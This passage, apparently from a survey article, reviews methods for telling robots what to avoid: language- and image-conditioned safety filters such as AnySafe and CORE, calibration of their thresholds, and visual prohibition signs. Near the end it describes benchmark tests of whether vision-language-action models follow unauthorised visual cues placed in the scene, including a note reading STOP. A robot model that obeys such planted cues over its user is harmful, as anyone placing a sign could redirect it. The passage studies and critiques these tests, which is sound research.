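The network was π0, a VLA that the researchers trained further on more than 300 demonstrations of putting objects into a box. All the demonstrations were safe, but without the filter the robot still often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With the filter, its runs were safe. Its success rate stayed about the same on average, although it fell on the most cluttered task, and the average time rose from 23 to 25 seconds. On the easiest task, success improved because the robot no longer hit the table and so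 stayed aligned with the fruit it was picking up.

The paper also applies the filter to a robot that received its task as a goal image. In simulated air hockey, a network called Octo had to hit the puck into the goal without pressing into the table or exceeding the robot's joint limits. Further training on safe examples improved its scoring, but it kept violating the limits. With the filter, it stayed within them at every stage of training and scored about as often as without it, so a goal image can be combined with a hard constraint.

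### Remarks that enlarge the failure set

A user may think of a prohibition only when the robot is already moving. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets a person add one to a driving robot at any time, with remarks such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A detector finds the described object in the camera image and draws a box around it. The software projects the box onto the floor and adds that area to the failure set.

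The robot has to react before it reaches the area. In the simulation it moved at 0.1 m/s or more and could turn by at most 1 radian per second, so its tightest turn had a radius of 10 cm. If it was heading straight for a rug less than 10 cm away, it could not avoid ending up on the rug. The software therefore calculates every state from which the robot could no longer avoid the failure set. When the robot is about to enter one, a safety filter takes over the steering. Recalculating these states from scratch for every remark would be slow, so the software updates the previous solution only where the new area affects it, which took 3 seconds in one test.

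Santos and colleagues compared the filter with a planner that assigned a high penalty to the same detections. In a simulated home gym, the penalty planner failed to find a way around the weights and crashed. In a hallway with an expensive rug, it slowed down, found no other route and drove over the rug. The safety filter kept the robot out of both areas, but the filter was in control 24% of the time in the gym and 62% in the hallway. On a real robot, the penalty planner went around the caution tape but hit an ordinary obstacle. The robot with the filter avoided both and took 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a robot that had no information about the tape and drove through it. These were only a few scenes, but the planner showed the same weakness in the hallway as in the row of cells.

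The size of the forbidden area in the gym depended heavily on the wording of the remark. It was 0.83 times its true size after "floormat and weights", but about four times its true size after "exercise station", covering most of the room. When the person spoke late, with the robot almost at the mat, the filter couldn't keep the robot off completely and could only steer it away again as fast as possible.

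The update rule only adds areas to avoid, so a remark can't make the floor available to the robot again when the workout ends. The typed rules of Chae and colleagues, by contrast, can both lift a prohibition and impose it again.

### Limits that nobody mentioned

In all of these systems, a person has to notice the hazard and mention it. CORE, the system in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), instead receives only a general instruction to behave safely. A vision-language model uses the camera image to generate rules, each combining an object with one of four spatial terms: on, near, around or between. For example, it may mark the area around a wet-floor sign or between two traffic cones as unsafe, and the floor as safe.

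A segmentation network finds the objects in the image, and the software converts each rule into pixels. "Around" widens the object's outline, and "between" fills the space that the cones enclose. The software uses depth data to map these pixels onto a floor grid with cells 20 cm wide. It counts how often it has classified each cell as safe or unsafe, and the robot may enter a cell only if at least half of its counts are safe. The controller then applies the same kind of speed limit as for surgical instruments, so a robot 40 cm from the boundary may approach it at no more than 0.1 m/s.

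The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street. In half of the 60 trials, the planner tried to lead the robot somewhere unsafe.

| Version | Handled unsafe tasks correctly | Completed safe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 96.6% | 100% |
| General rules written before seeing the place | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary obstacle avoidance | 0% | 100% |

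The general rules did badly because a language model that hasn't seen the building can only guess what might be there. For example, "Avoid hazard signs" doesn't help with a row of cones. On a real four-legged robot, CORE handled 86.6% of 30 trials correctly, and most failures came from putting a rule in the wrong place or not recognising an object.

CORE's vision-language model took about four seconds per image and identified 85% of the unsafe areas in 100 test images. The robot did better in the simulated trials, probably because it had several views of each hazard on the way. Some of the failures with unsafe tasks occurred when the model detected the hazard too late. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of journeys should be safe, but this assumes that their estimate of how often the model misses a hazard also holds in new places.

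CORE also can't infer a prohibition that has no visible sign. For example, an heirloom vase may look like any other vase, while a line of cones is recognizable as a barrier.

### What a click could replace

VoxPoser uses the user's words to find the vase, but the user could click on it instead. A segmentation network could outline the vase from the click, and depth cameras could then locate it as before.

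VoxPoser uses the same function to write the same kind of number into cells around an object, whether the robot should approach the object or avoid it. The robot moves toward objects marked in the affordance map and keeps away from those marked in the avoidance map. The language model chooses the avoidance map because of the words "watch out for". Without them, a click on the vase could mean either "avoid this" or "bring me this".

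Tölle and colleagues could specify obstacles without words only because they had already written a program that treats every box as off limits. A user interface could do the same with a red brush for "avoid" and a green one for "fetch". As with the buttons in a robot vacuum's app, somebody would have to fix the meaning of the colours beforehand, and the user would have to know it.

Another option is to have the robot avoid everything but the target by default. *Affordance Field Intervention* makes everything in the scene except the target repel the gripper, so the user only has to indicate what the robot should fetch. But this treats a sponge and a vase alike. It also switches the repulsion off close to the gripper and around the target, because otherwise the robot could never grasp anything. A vase right next to the drawer handle could therefore stop repelling the gripper where the gripper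 is most likely to hit it.

Instructions in words can also include details that a click or a default does not provide. In the household benchmark, a rule can keep the robot 50 cm from a baby and slow it to 60% of its speed within 30 cm. *NORM-Nav* (2026), a system for mobile robots, accepts instructions about which side of an object to pass on and puts a higher cost on the other side. A person could also set each of these with a slider or an arrow, but only if the designer had included one.

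## AnySafe: a photograph of the forbidden outcome

Some prohibitions are hard to draw on a map or attach to an object because they concern a result. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety filter for such cases. The user gives the filter a constraint image, a photograph of a state the robot must never bring about, and the filter overrides any movement that would lead to a state too similar to it. In the main experiment, a robot arm sweeps chocolates around a table with a brush. When the constraint image shows the chocolates in one corner, the filter stops the arm from sweeping them there. If the user replaces it with a photograph of the chocolates in a different corner, the arm is allowed to sweep them into the first.

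The user supplies only a picture of the forbidden outcome, with no words or coordinates. AnySafe uses DINO-WM, the world model that other researchers used to plan toward goal images, but its robot must avoid what the picture shows.

### How close the robot will come

Like the filter that Santos and colleagues built for a driving robot, AnySafe has to determine from which states the robot can still avoid failure. It does this with reachability analysis, based on a safety value function that measures how close the robot will come to failure even if it does its best to stay away from now on.

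Agrawal and colleagues first test a simulated car that always drives at 1 m/s and turns by at most 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 80 cm. Suppose it is heading straight for the centre of a forbidden circle with a radius of 50 cm. If it is 80 cm from the edge and turns as sharply as it can, it passes 23 cm outside the circle, so its safety value is 23 cm. If it is only 30 cm from the edge, the sharpest turn still takes it 17 cm inside, so its value is −17 cm, even though it hasn't entered the circle yet. To stay out, it has to start turning at least about 52 cm from the edge.

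In its simplest form, the value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ m(z), max V(z′) }

where m(z) is the margin, or how far the robot is from failure right now, and z′ is the state after the next action. The maximum runs over all the actions the robot could take. For the car 80 cm from the edge, the margin is 80 cm, the best continuation has a value of 23 cm, and V is the smaller of the two.

An ordinary reward adds up over time, so a robot can make up for a bad moment later. This formula instead takes the minimum, which keeps only the worst moment. If a robot spilled tea and then mopped it up, its value at the start would still be negative, as a prohibition requires.

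A computer can work out V for the car on a grid because three numbers describe the car's position and heading. An embedding contains hundreds of numbers, far too many for a grid. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore trained a neural network to estimate V by having a simulated robot practise inside a world model's predictions. Their filter can stop a robot from spilling the contents of a bag, an outcome that is very hard to describe with a formula. The filter's margin came from a classifier, a network trained on images labelled as failures or non-failures. The classifier was part of the filter's training, so prohibiting something new required new labels and a new filter.

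### From a photograph to a failure set

AnySafe replaces the classifier with a comparison between the current scene and the constraint image. A small network called the projector converts the embedding of each into a new vector. AnySafe then calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The margin is the negative of this similarity, so it shrinks as the scene comes to resemble the constraint image. The failure set contains every state whose similarity to the constraint image reaches a threshold.

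The value function now depends on both the photograph and the scene. It estimates the highest similarity to the photograph that the scene will reach if the robot does all it can to keep the similarity low. The filter uses this estimate to enforce the photograph as a hard constraint. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and a person is steering the brush toward the forbidden corner. For each movement, the world model predicts the resulting embedding. If the robot could then keep the similarity at or below 0.65, the filter allows the movement. If the similarity would reach 0.85 whatever the robot did, the filter substitutes a fallback movement.

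A filter that switches completely between two movements can stop the robot from doing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter of this type kept a robot from spilling a bag but also stopped it from lifting the bag. The paper proposes smooth corrections to the robot's movement instead.

Agrawal and colleagues wanted one filter to work with any photograph a user supplies, so they varied the photograph during training. Each practice run starts from a random scene and takes a random image from the world model's training data as its constraint. The network learns to avoid thousands of states and to interpolate between them. Practice takes place inside the world model, so no real sweets have to land in forbidden places. The car's world model was trained on 4,000 recorded drives with random steering. The arm's was trained on 1,300 recordings, 1,000 of random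 movements and 300 with a person in control.

The car's filter missed more unsafe states without this variety. When the researchers trained it on only nine representative constraint images and matched the user's photograph to the nearest one, it classified 22.1% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 8.2% for the full method.

### Setting the threshold with nine pairs

AnySafe uses conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled examples, to decide when an outcome is too similar to the forbidden one. Someone has to mark which pairs of images should count as the same failure. The method makes no assumption about how the similarity scores are distributed.

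Suppose a person marks nine pairs in which she considers the sweets to be in the same forbidden place. The projector gives these pairs similarities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83 and 0.78. She will accept a miss rate of 10%, so the filter may overlook one matching pair in ten. For N pairs and a miss rate of α, the threshold is the similarity at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, counting from the highest. Here that is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the threshold is the ninth similarity, 0.78.

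If a tenth matching pair comes from the same source as the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to be the least similar. The filter misses the new pair only if that pair scores below 0.78, which would make it the least similar of the ten, so the chance of a miss is one in ten.

With eight pairs, the rule would require the ninth-highest value, which doesn't exist. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives the general minimum as 1/α − 1 examples, which is nine for a 10% miss rate and 99 for 1%.

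The 10% miss rate is an average over many possible sets of nine pairs. If all nine pairs in a particular set happen to be unusually similar, the threshold ends up too high. The chance that all nine come from the most similar 80% is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, and in that case the filter would miss more than 20% of matching pairs. The average also covers all the photographs a user might supply, so the miss rate for one particular photograph could be higher. Calibration limits only misses, so a filter that treated every scene as a failure would still meet the 10% limit.

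Agrawal and colleagues calibrate the similarity score but apply the threshold to the value function, so a user can change the threshold without retraining anything. They prove that this is correct if the value function is exact, because subtracting a constant from every margin subtracts the same constant from the worst one. But the filter uses a trained network that only approximates the value function, and the calibration doesn't cover the network's errors.

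### A car that must avoid a photographed spot

The simulated car drives in a square area 3 m wide. The constraint image shows the car in the place it must avoid, and the filter receives only overhead images of the car. Because the simulator provides exact positions, Agrawal and colleagues could calculate which states were truly unsafe and check the filter's classifications against them for 50 constraint images.

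AnySafe reports a false positive rate of 0.082, compared with 0.480 for a version without the projector. A false positive here must be an unsafe state that the filter classified as safe, rather than a false alarm, as the term usually suggests. Together with the reported precision and recall, these rates imply that about 78% of all states are "positive", and that the share rises to about 91% when the forbidden circle shrinks to a radius of 30 cm. Only safe states become more common when the circle shrinks, so "positive" must mean safe.

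| Filter | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states classified as unsafe | Fallback steering stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions, one fixed place | 3.0% | 1.8% | 96.0% |
| Exact positions, any place | 5.0% | 2.3% | 98.8% |
| Images, one fixed place | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |

The last column gives the safe rate. The car started from 250 positions where a perfect driver could have avoided the forbidden place, and the filter's fallback steering controlled it throughout. With AnySafe, the car entered the forbidden place in 19 of the 250 runs.

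Agrawal and colleagues describe AnySafe as comparable to the filter for one fixed place. That is fair for the fallback steering, but AnySafe missed twice the share of unsafe states that the fixed filter did. The projector made a much bigger difference. Without it, the software compares the world model's raw embeddings, and it missed almost half of the unsafe states.

The researchers had calibrated the similarity threshold to a miss rate of 0.5%, yet the finished filter missed 8.2% of unsafe states. Unsafe states include those where the car is still outside the circle but can no longer turn away in time. The filter needs a good world model and value function, as well as a good similarity score, to recognise these states.

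The same filter could enforce forbidden places of different sizes. With thresholds calibrated for circles of 30, 40 and 50 cm, the car's closest approach averaged 38, 48 and 57 cm. Some runs still had violations, with safe rates between 88% and 92%.

### Sweeping sweets with a robot arm

On the real table, a person steered a seven-jointed Franka arm while the filter checked each movement. The arm could only slide the brush across the table and rotate it. To measure the filter's performance, Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 trajectories, each sweeping the sweets close to a different forbidden place. They then replayed the movements from the same starting positions with the filter on and the matching photograph as its constraint.

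The researchers compared AnySafe with three fixed filters like Nakamura and colleagues', each trained for its own region of the table. For each photograph, they used the fixed filter whose region fitted best. AnySafe had a higher success rate, and the sweets came within the threshold distance of the forbidden place less than 2% of the time.

Part of this advantage comes from the design of the comparison, since three filters can't fit 30 different places. A clearer test added one constraint between the second and third regions and measured each filter's safety values while the arm swept sweets across all four. AnySafe detected the danger in the new region, but none of the fixed filters did. In the three original regions, AnySafe's values were similar to those of the specialised filters. A version without the projector produced values too noisy to use.

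Agrawal and colleagues also changed the accepted miss rate for the arm. At 10%, the threshold can exclude the least similar tenth of the matching pairs, but at 1% it must include nearly all of them. The failure set is therefore larger at 1%, and in 15 replayed sweeps the filter intervened earlier and kept the sweets further away.

### The corner, the sweets or the lamp

A photograph of sweets in the left corner of a table, taken by lamplight, could forbid at least three things.

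| New scene | If the corner is forbidden | If sweets are forbidden | If lamplight is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons in the left corner, daylight | Violation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sweets in the middle, daylight | Allowed | Violation | Allowed |
| Empty table, lamplight | Allowed | Allowed | Violation |

AnySafe forbids the corner because Agrawal and colleagues trained its projector on the sweets' position. They located the sweets' centres of mass in images from 300 recordings and trained the projector to give a high similarity to images with the sweets in nearly the same place. Lighting had no effect on the target, so training encouraged the projector to ignore it. If the researchers had used the number of sweets as the target, the same photograph would have led AnySafe to forbid having that many sweets on the table.

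The car experiment involved a similar choice. The published target similarity for two images is 1 − d²/√2, cut off at −1, where d is the distance in metres between the car's positions. The target is about 0.82 for positions 50 cm apart and 0.29 for positions 1 m apart. The formula doesn't include the car's heading, so a photograph of the car facing north forbids that spot whichever way the car is facing. A user who only wanted to forbid driving north through it couldn't show this with a photograph.

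The heading still matters for predicting whether the car can turn away in time. The projector removes the heading, so the safe rate fell to 50.4% when the researchers fed the projector's output to the whole filter instead of only to the similarity score.

In effect, the training target is the incomplete sentence "the objects must not be at …", and the photograph completes it. Agrawal and colleagues do something similar for their readers by using the words "shouldn't be in" to explain the photographs in their opening figure. The button on a robot vacuum's app has the same role, but the vacuum's owner can read it. AnySafe's users never see the training target and might reasonably expect their photograph to mean something else.

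Given a photograph of a broken vase, the filter would probably forbid the wrong thing. A projector trained on positions would treat an intact vase almost the same as shards in the same spot. The filter would therefore keep the vase, whole or broken, away from that spot, but it wouldn't stop the robot from breaking the vase somewhere else. To forbid breakage, someone would have to label images of whole and broken vases, train a new projector on them and then retrain the value function, which learned from the old projector's scores. The world model would also need recordings in which vases break.

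The paper names two limits. AnySafe can only adapt to constraint images like those in the world model's training data. The constraint between two regions was new to the fixed filters, but its image resembled AnySafe's training data, with the same sweets on the same table. A phone photograph from a different angle might not work. The projector also needs dense labels, which give a degree of similarity for each pair of images rather than a "yes" or "no". For positions, distance provides this automatically, but it is less clear how similar a cracked vase is to a shattered one.

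### Hazards that the embedding leaves out

The projector can only use what the world model's embedding contains. Mootz and colleagues tested what happens when the embedding omits a hazard. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with one movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so the same push is dangerous in one scene and safe in the other.

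A filter that used the planner's embedding gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, because the embedding left out the block, which was visible in the camera image. A filter with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, gave the right answer for both scenes in 86% of pairs.

Calibration partly hid the difference between the two filters. Both had a permitted miss rate of 2%, and both let through about 2% of dangerous pushes overall, but most dangerous pushes involved the walls. The filter on the planner's embedding couldn't detect the block and let through 15.3% of the pushes that were dangerous because of it, while the filter with its own encoder let through 2.9%. The filter on the planner's embedding also refused 30% of safe pushes, compared with 16% for the other, and the ball reached 39% of its reachable goals, compared with 72%.

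Mootz and colleagues list AnySafe among the designs that add a component to an unchanged world model, so in principle it has the same weakness, but they didn't test it. For the arm, AnySafe uses DINOv2, which probably keeps more information about the scene than an encoder trained only to predict a ball.

Some hazards don't show up in a photograph. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan in time in every trial.

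In the other experiment, a robot tilted an opaque bottle of rice. The forbidden outcome, rice spilled on the plate, would be easy to photograph, but the camera can't show whether the bottle is full. The camera-only world model rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once. A robot carrying a cup of tea past a laptop would have the same problem if its camera couldn't see into the cup.

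The world model can also be wrong about things the camera does show. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), a world model's prediction errors can make a filter too cautious or, more dangerously, overconfident in unsafe regions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that such filters may classify risky situations as safe when the training data contained nothing like them. This matters for AnySafe because there are often no recordings of the outcomes people most want to forbid.

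### A sentence in place of the picture

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (August 2026) keeps the safety value function but replaces the photograph with a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle". Part of π0.5, a VLA, processes the sentence together with two camera views and the arm's position. The software averages the output into a list of 2,048 numbers, which the value function takes as input. The filter is separate from whatever controls the robot, which is useful because VLAs often fail to follow prohibitions in their instructions.

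The researchers compared one filter for all rules with a set of separate filters, each trained for a single rule. All tasks were simulated, and each result comes from 50 scenes.

| Task and measure | No filter | Separate filters | One filter, rule in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a block: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Carrying a block: completed | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 58% | 72% |
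| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: completed | 0% | 34% | 52% |

When stacking three blocks, the filter that takes a sentence did better than the separate filters on both collisions and completed runs. With it, the robot hit fewer forbidden objects when carrying but completed fewer runs, and it hit more forbidden objects when wiping. Combining many rules in one network seems feasible, but the filter is not a reliable safeguard. The robot still hit a forbidden object in almost half of the carrying scenes, and wiping became nearly useless while remaining unsafe. Better vision alone wouldn't fix this, because a version that received the objects' exact positions also had a 46% collision rate when carrying. In the failed runs, the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle, or dodged one forbidden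 object and hit another. Without depth information, the filter also can't distinguish an arm that is touching an obstacle from one that is passing in front of it.

The sentence affected which object the filter protected. To test this, the researchers set up scenes with two objects, named only one as forbidden, and steered the arm toward each in turn. When carrying, the arm touched the permitted object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. When wiping, it touched the permitted object in 56% of runs and the forbidden one in 38%.

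With objects that were absent from the filter's training, such as a moka pot and a yellow book, most of this difference disappeared in the carrying task. The arm touched the permitted object in 60% of runs and the forbidden one in 52%. In the wiping task it touched them in 70% and 56%, so the filter intervened less there. The stacking rule carried over better to new conditions. The robot picked up three blocks in new colours in the right order in 82% of runs, cylinders in new colours in 72%, and four blocks in new colours in 44%.

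These results can't be compared directly with AnySafe's, because the language-conditioned filter had to protect objects from a whole arm moving in three dimensions, while AnySafe's arm only slid a brush across a table. The instruction "avoid the wine bottle" applies wherever the bottle stands, whereas AnySafe's photograph marks a place, which would stay forbidden after the bottle had moved. But a photograph can show exactly which arrangement of sweets to avoid, which would take a long, clumsy sentence to describe.

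The sentence also depends on a training target that it doesn't state. Its words select an object, but the filter learned what "avoid" means from a formula the researchers wrote. During training, the simulator measured the distance between the named object and every part of the arm, and counted anything closer than 2 cm as a failure. For stacking, the target was the gripper's distance from the correct block.

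A vision-language model might remove the need for a formula, because it could detect from an image whether the robot had broken the rule. The researchers tested eleven such models on 500 simulated images, half of which showed a violation.

| Model | Violations detected | Safe images recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% |
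| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 64.0% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Even the most accurate model missed more than 40% of violations. Qwen3-VL-8B labeled every case safe, as did one of the five models not in the table, and two others came close. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected the most violations but rejected almost two thirds of the safe images. Sequences of ten frames didn't help, and Gemini detected only 37.6% of the violations in them.

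Some of the difficulty is basic perception. When the researchers asked which object the gripper was holding, Gemini was right 74% of the time, and no other model was right more than 52% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the researchers judged these too unreliable to supply training labels. They kept using the simulator's distances, which work only for rules that someone has already expressed as a distance.

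## Prohibition signs and painted obstacles in the camera image

AnySafe uses a photograph to tell a robot what to avoid, but nothing in the photograph marks it as a prohibition. The same picture of sweets in a corner could be a goal image for another robot. A no-smoking sign, by contrast, shows the prohibition with a red circle and slash. If robots could read such marks, a user could forbid something by drawing on the camera image or sticking a sign on a vase.

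### Whether a picture can negate

Sol Worth, a painter and filmmaker who became a communications scholar, argued in his 1975 essay "Pictures Can't Say Ain't" that pictures cannot express negation. His colleague Larry Gross sets out the argument in *Sol Worth and the Study of Visual Communications* (1980). Worth held that pictures have meaning, since someone makes them on purpose and viewers use learned conventions to work out what the maker meant. But a picture shows only what is on its surface, so its maker cannot use it to specify which of the countless missing things they want to declare absent.

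A photograph of a dry laptop, for example, contains no spilt tea, but it also contains no cat and no newspaper, and all three absences look the same. Leaving the tea out therefore can't convey "no tea on the laptop". A goal image of the kitchen table conveys so few prohibitions for the same reason. Worth added that pictures are not statements that can be true or false. People misled by a photograph take it as a false affirmation, not as a negation.

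Worth classed no-smoking signs as "linguistic uses of visual form", not as counterexamples to his claim that pictures cannot express negation. On this view, the slash works as a word even though it is drawn.

Other scholars disagree. *Can pictures say no or not* examines a set of advertisements and concludes that pictures can express "no". It borrows from linguistics the distinction between negation, as in "the vase is not on the table", and denial, which rejects someone else's claim. According to The Non Sequitur's *OSSA Day 3*, a similar distinction came up after a talk by Leo Groarke. His classic example of negation in an image was a crossed-out coat hanger, a symbol of the pro-choice movement, and Paul van den Hoven asked whether such images show refutation instead. The hanger symbol does seem to reject a practice rather than report that no hangers are present.

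A robot needs a prohibition, which neither describes a scene nor rejects a claim. The linguist Arnold Zwicky notes in *Visual negations* (2025) that an X or a slash over an image or phrase normally means that the thing shown or named is banned. His example is a protest sign with an X over the words "NO KINGS". The sign can be read as supporting kings if the two negatives cancel, as in standard English, or as opposing them if the X reinforces the "no", as in "I don't see no cats".

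This puzzle is good evidence that the X works like a word. It applies to whatever lies under it, it combines with other negatives, and it doesn't resemble what it means. Its meaning also varies with the setting. In much of Europe, a red line through a town's name on a road sign marks the end of the town rather than a prohibition.

A no-smoking sign is therefore best described as a short sentence with a picture as its noun. Worth was right that the picture of the cigarette doesn't express a "no" by itself, and his critics are right that the whole sign does. A robot can't work out what a slash means just by seeing it more sharply. Someone has to teach it the meaning, or it has to learn from examples of people using slashes.

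A reader who knows that a slash means prohibition still has to work out how much of the picture it applies to. A crossed-out picture of a two-fingered gripper closing on a mug could forbid touching this mug, touching any mug, or using that type of gripper. People decide which one is meant by guessing what the sign is for. A robot that took the sign literally could push the mug off the table with its forearm without violating it.

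### Arrows and circles, but no cross

In *Robotic Visual Instruction*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2025) designed two marks that users draw on the camera image to command a robot, partly for places such as libraries and hospitals where talking to it would be out of place. An arrow means "move this from here to there", a circle means "pick this up" or "select this", and the two together mean "rotate this". Colours show the order of the steps, with green for the first, blue for the second and pink for the third.

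A vision-language model examines the marked image and writes a plan and a short program with functions such as "move" and "grasp". Meanwhile, a detector finds the tail, bends and head of each arrow, and the system uses depth data to convert them into points in space. The robot moves toward one point until it is close enough, then toward the next. It succeeded in 87.5% of attempts on eight real-world tasks that were new to the system, with ten attempts at each. Two systems that were given the same tasks in words, one of them VoxPoser, averaged 45% or less.

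None of the marks means "avoid". If a user circles the vase as a warning, the circle means "pick it up" in this notation.

The user could bend the arrow around the vase instead, but the robot keeps only the points that the detector finds. If the arrow follows a half-circle of radius 20 cm around the vase, and the detector finds its two ends and its highest point, a robot moving in straight lines between these points passes about 14 cm from the centre of the vase. If the detector finds only the two ends, the path goes through the vase. The cost function that the robot minimises along the way includes its distance from the next point, or the angle it still has to turn, but no term for other objects.

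Li and colleagues trained their model on 15,000 examples covering five skills: moving, rotating and picking up objects, and opening and closing drawers. To add a cross to the notation, they would need to decide what it means. They would also need new examples with crosses, a detector that finds them, and a function that makes the robot keep away from whatever the cross covers.

### A grammar of signs for robots

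Qian, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-VIFO*, propose a much larger vocabulary that does include prohibitions. They argue that today's public and industrial signs mainly address people and leave out much of what a robot needs to know, such as whether it may handle an object. Their signs have five parts:

s = (g, a, p, t, m)

The shape and colour of the frame g show which of eight types a sign belongs to, including prohibition, mandatory action, hazard warning and permission. The other parts of the sign are a robot a, an action p, a target t and an optional modifier m, such as a direction. A prohibition frame around a gripper, a symbol for grasping and a vase would mean the robot must not grasp the vase.

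Naming the action separately helps clarify how much a slash covers, because a sign against grasping differs from one against placing. But the grammar allows a negative in three places, since the frame can prohibit, the modifier can negate, and the action can be "avoid". A prohibition frame around "avoid" and a vase might mean that the robot must avoid the vase or that it must not avoid it, the same ambiguity as in the X over "NO KINGS". Qian and colleagues give no rule for such combinations. They say the signs still need testing with people, with different robots and alongside existing signs.

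They also built a benchmark in which signs are one of eight families of visual cue. The others include written text, arrows and similar symbols, hand gestures, highlights, QR codes and faint images of an object's future path. Software inserted these cues into the robot's camera view in 40 simulated tasks, which gave 1,347 combinations of task and cue. The cues in about 141 of these combinations (10.5%) encode a rule or constraint, and some of those may require an action rather than prohibit one. The cues in 80% of the combinations identify an object, a region or a spatial relation.

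The benchmark tested seven VLAs. Each first answered four multiple-choice questions about whether an image contained a cue, what the cue meant, what it referred to and what the robot should do. The robots then had to act in three situations: when the instruction was only to follow the visual cue and complete the task, when the instruction and the cue specified different tasks, and when there was a cue but no instruction.

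| VLA | Ordinary tasks, no cue | All four questions right | Cue's task, when told to follow the cue | Instructed task, with a conflicting cue | Cue's task, with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 90.7% | 59.8% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 1.2% | 55.5% | 94.6% | 49.7% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 16.6% | 33.5% | 95.4% | 35.6% |
| Action-Sketcher | 96.9% | 1.9% | 61.2% | 83.6% | 60.1% |
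| InstructVLA | 95.8% | 17.6% | 50.9% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 98.9% | 11.5% | 56.8% | 92.7% | 44.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.7% | 8.4% | 40.6% | 88.9% | 32.4% |

Even the best model, InstructVLA, answered all four questions correctly for only 17.6% of the cues, although it got more than half of each type of question right. Answering correctly also didn't guarantee that a model would follow the cue. MolmoAct2 answered 76.7% of questions about signs correctly, its best result for any cue family, yet it completed only 31.4% of the tasks that signs specified. Action-Sketcher almost never answered all four questions correctly but followed the most cues.

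These figures come from cues that software overlaid on the image, where nothing can hide them. Qian and colleagues also placed text cards, signs and codes in the simulated scene as solid objects. Accuracy on the questions fell by an average of 17.7 percentage points, and the share of cues that the robots followed when instructed dropped by 29 points. Qian and colleagues suggest that objects can block a real sign, the robot can knock it aside, and it looks different from another angle.

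### Scoring something that should not happen

The benchmark scores its robot trials on task completion. This works for an arrow pointing to a drawer, but like a goal image, it doesn't account for a vase knocked over on the way. A robot that stopped because of a sign against touching the vase would score zero. A test of prohibitions would need to report a violation rate alongside the completion rate, as Deng and colleagues did for their planners.

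The scores for conflicting cues have the same limitation. None of the seven VLAs ever completed the cue's task when the instruction specified another. Qian and colleagues conclude that words take priority, but add that the robots may simply have been bad at following cues. Action-Sketcher completed 96.9% of ordinary tasks but 83.6% of its instructed tasks when a conflicting cue was in view, which suggests that the cue sometimes disturbed the robot without redirecting it. The score for unauthorised cue following doesn't measure this disturbance.

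The results without an instruction are also hard to interpret. OpenVLA-OFT completed none of the cue's tasks when told to follow the cue, but 59.8% when told nothing. If it had been reading the cues, an instruction to follow them should not have lowered its success rate so much. More likely, many scenes suggest an obvious task, which the robot performs out of habit unless an unfamiliar sentence disrupts this. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that such habits may explain some of the behaviour. A test with neither a cue nor an instruction would show how much, but the main results don't include one.

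### The note with STOP on it

Qian and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm. In one trial, they told the robot to follow a note that described a cup-stacking task, and it stacked the cups. In the other, they told it to stack the cups, and it did so even though the note had the word STOP on it. They count this second result as correct because the instruction came from the user and nobody had authorised the note.

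The two trials can't show whether the robot noticed the note, because stacking the cups was correct both times and a robot that ignored every note would have passed. In simulation, π0.5 correctly answered only 19.9% of the questions about whether a cue was present and 11.4% of those about what the cue meant. It may have treated the word STOP as an irrelevant mark.

The verdict itself may also be wrong. A person who saw a STOP note next to a machine would probably pause and find out who had put it there. If a colleague had left the note after noticing a cracked cup, the robot would be wrong to follow the original instruction.

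### A robot that obeyed road signs

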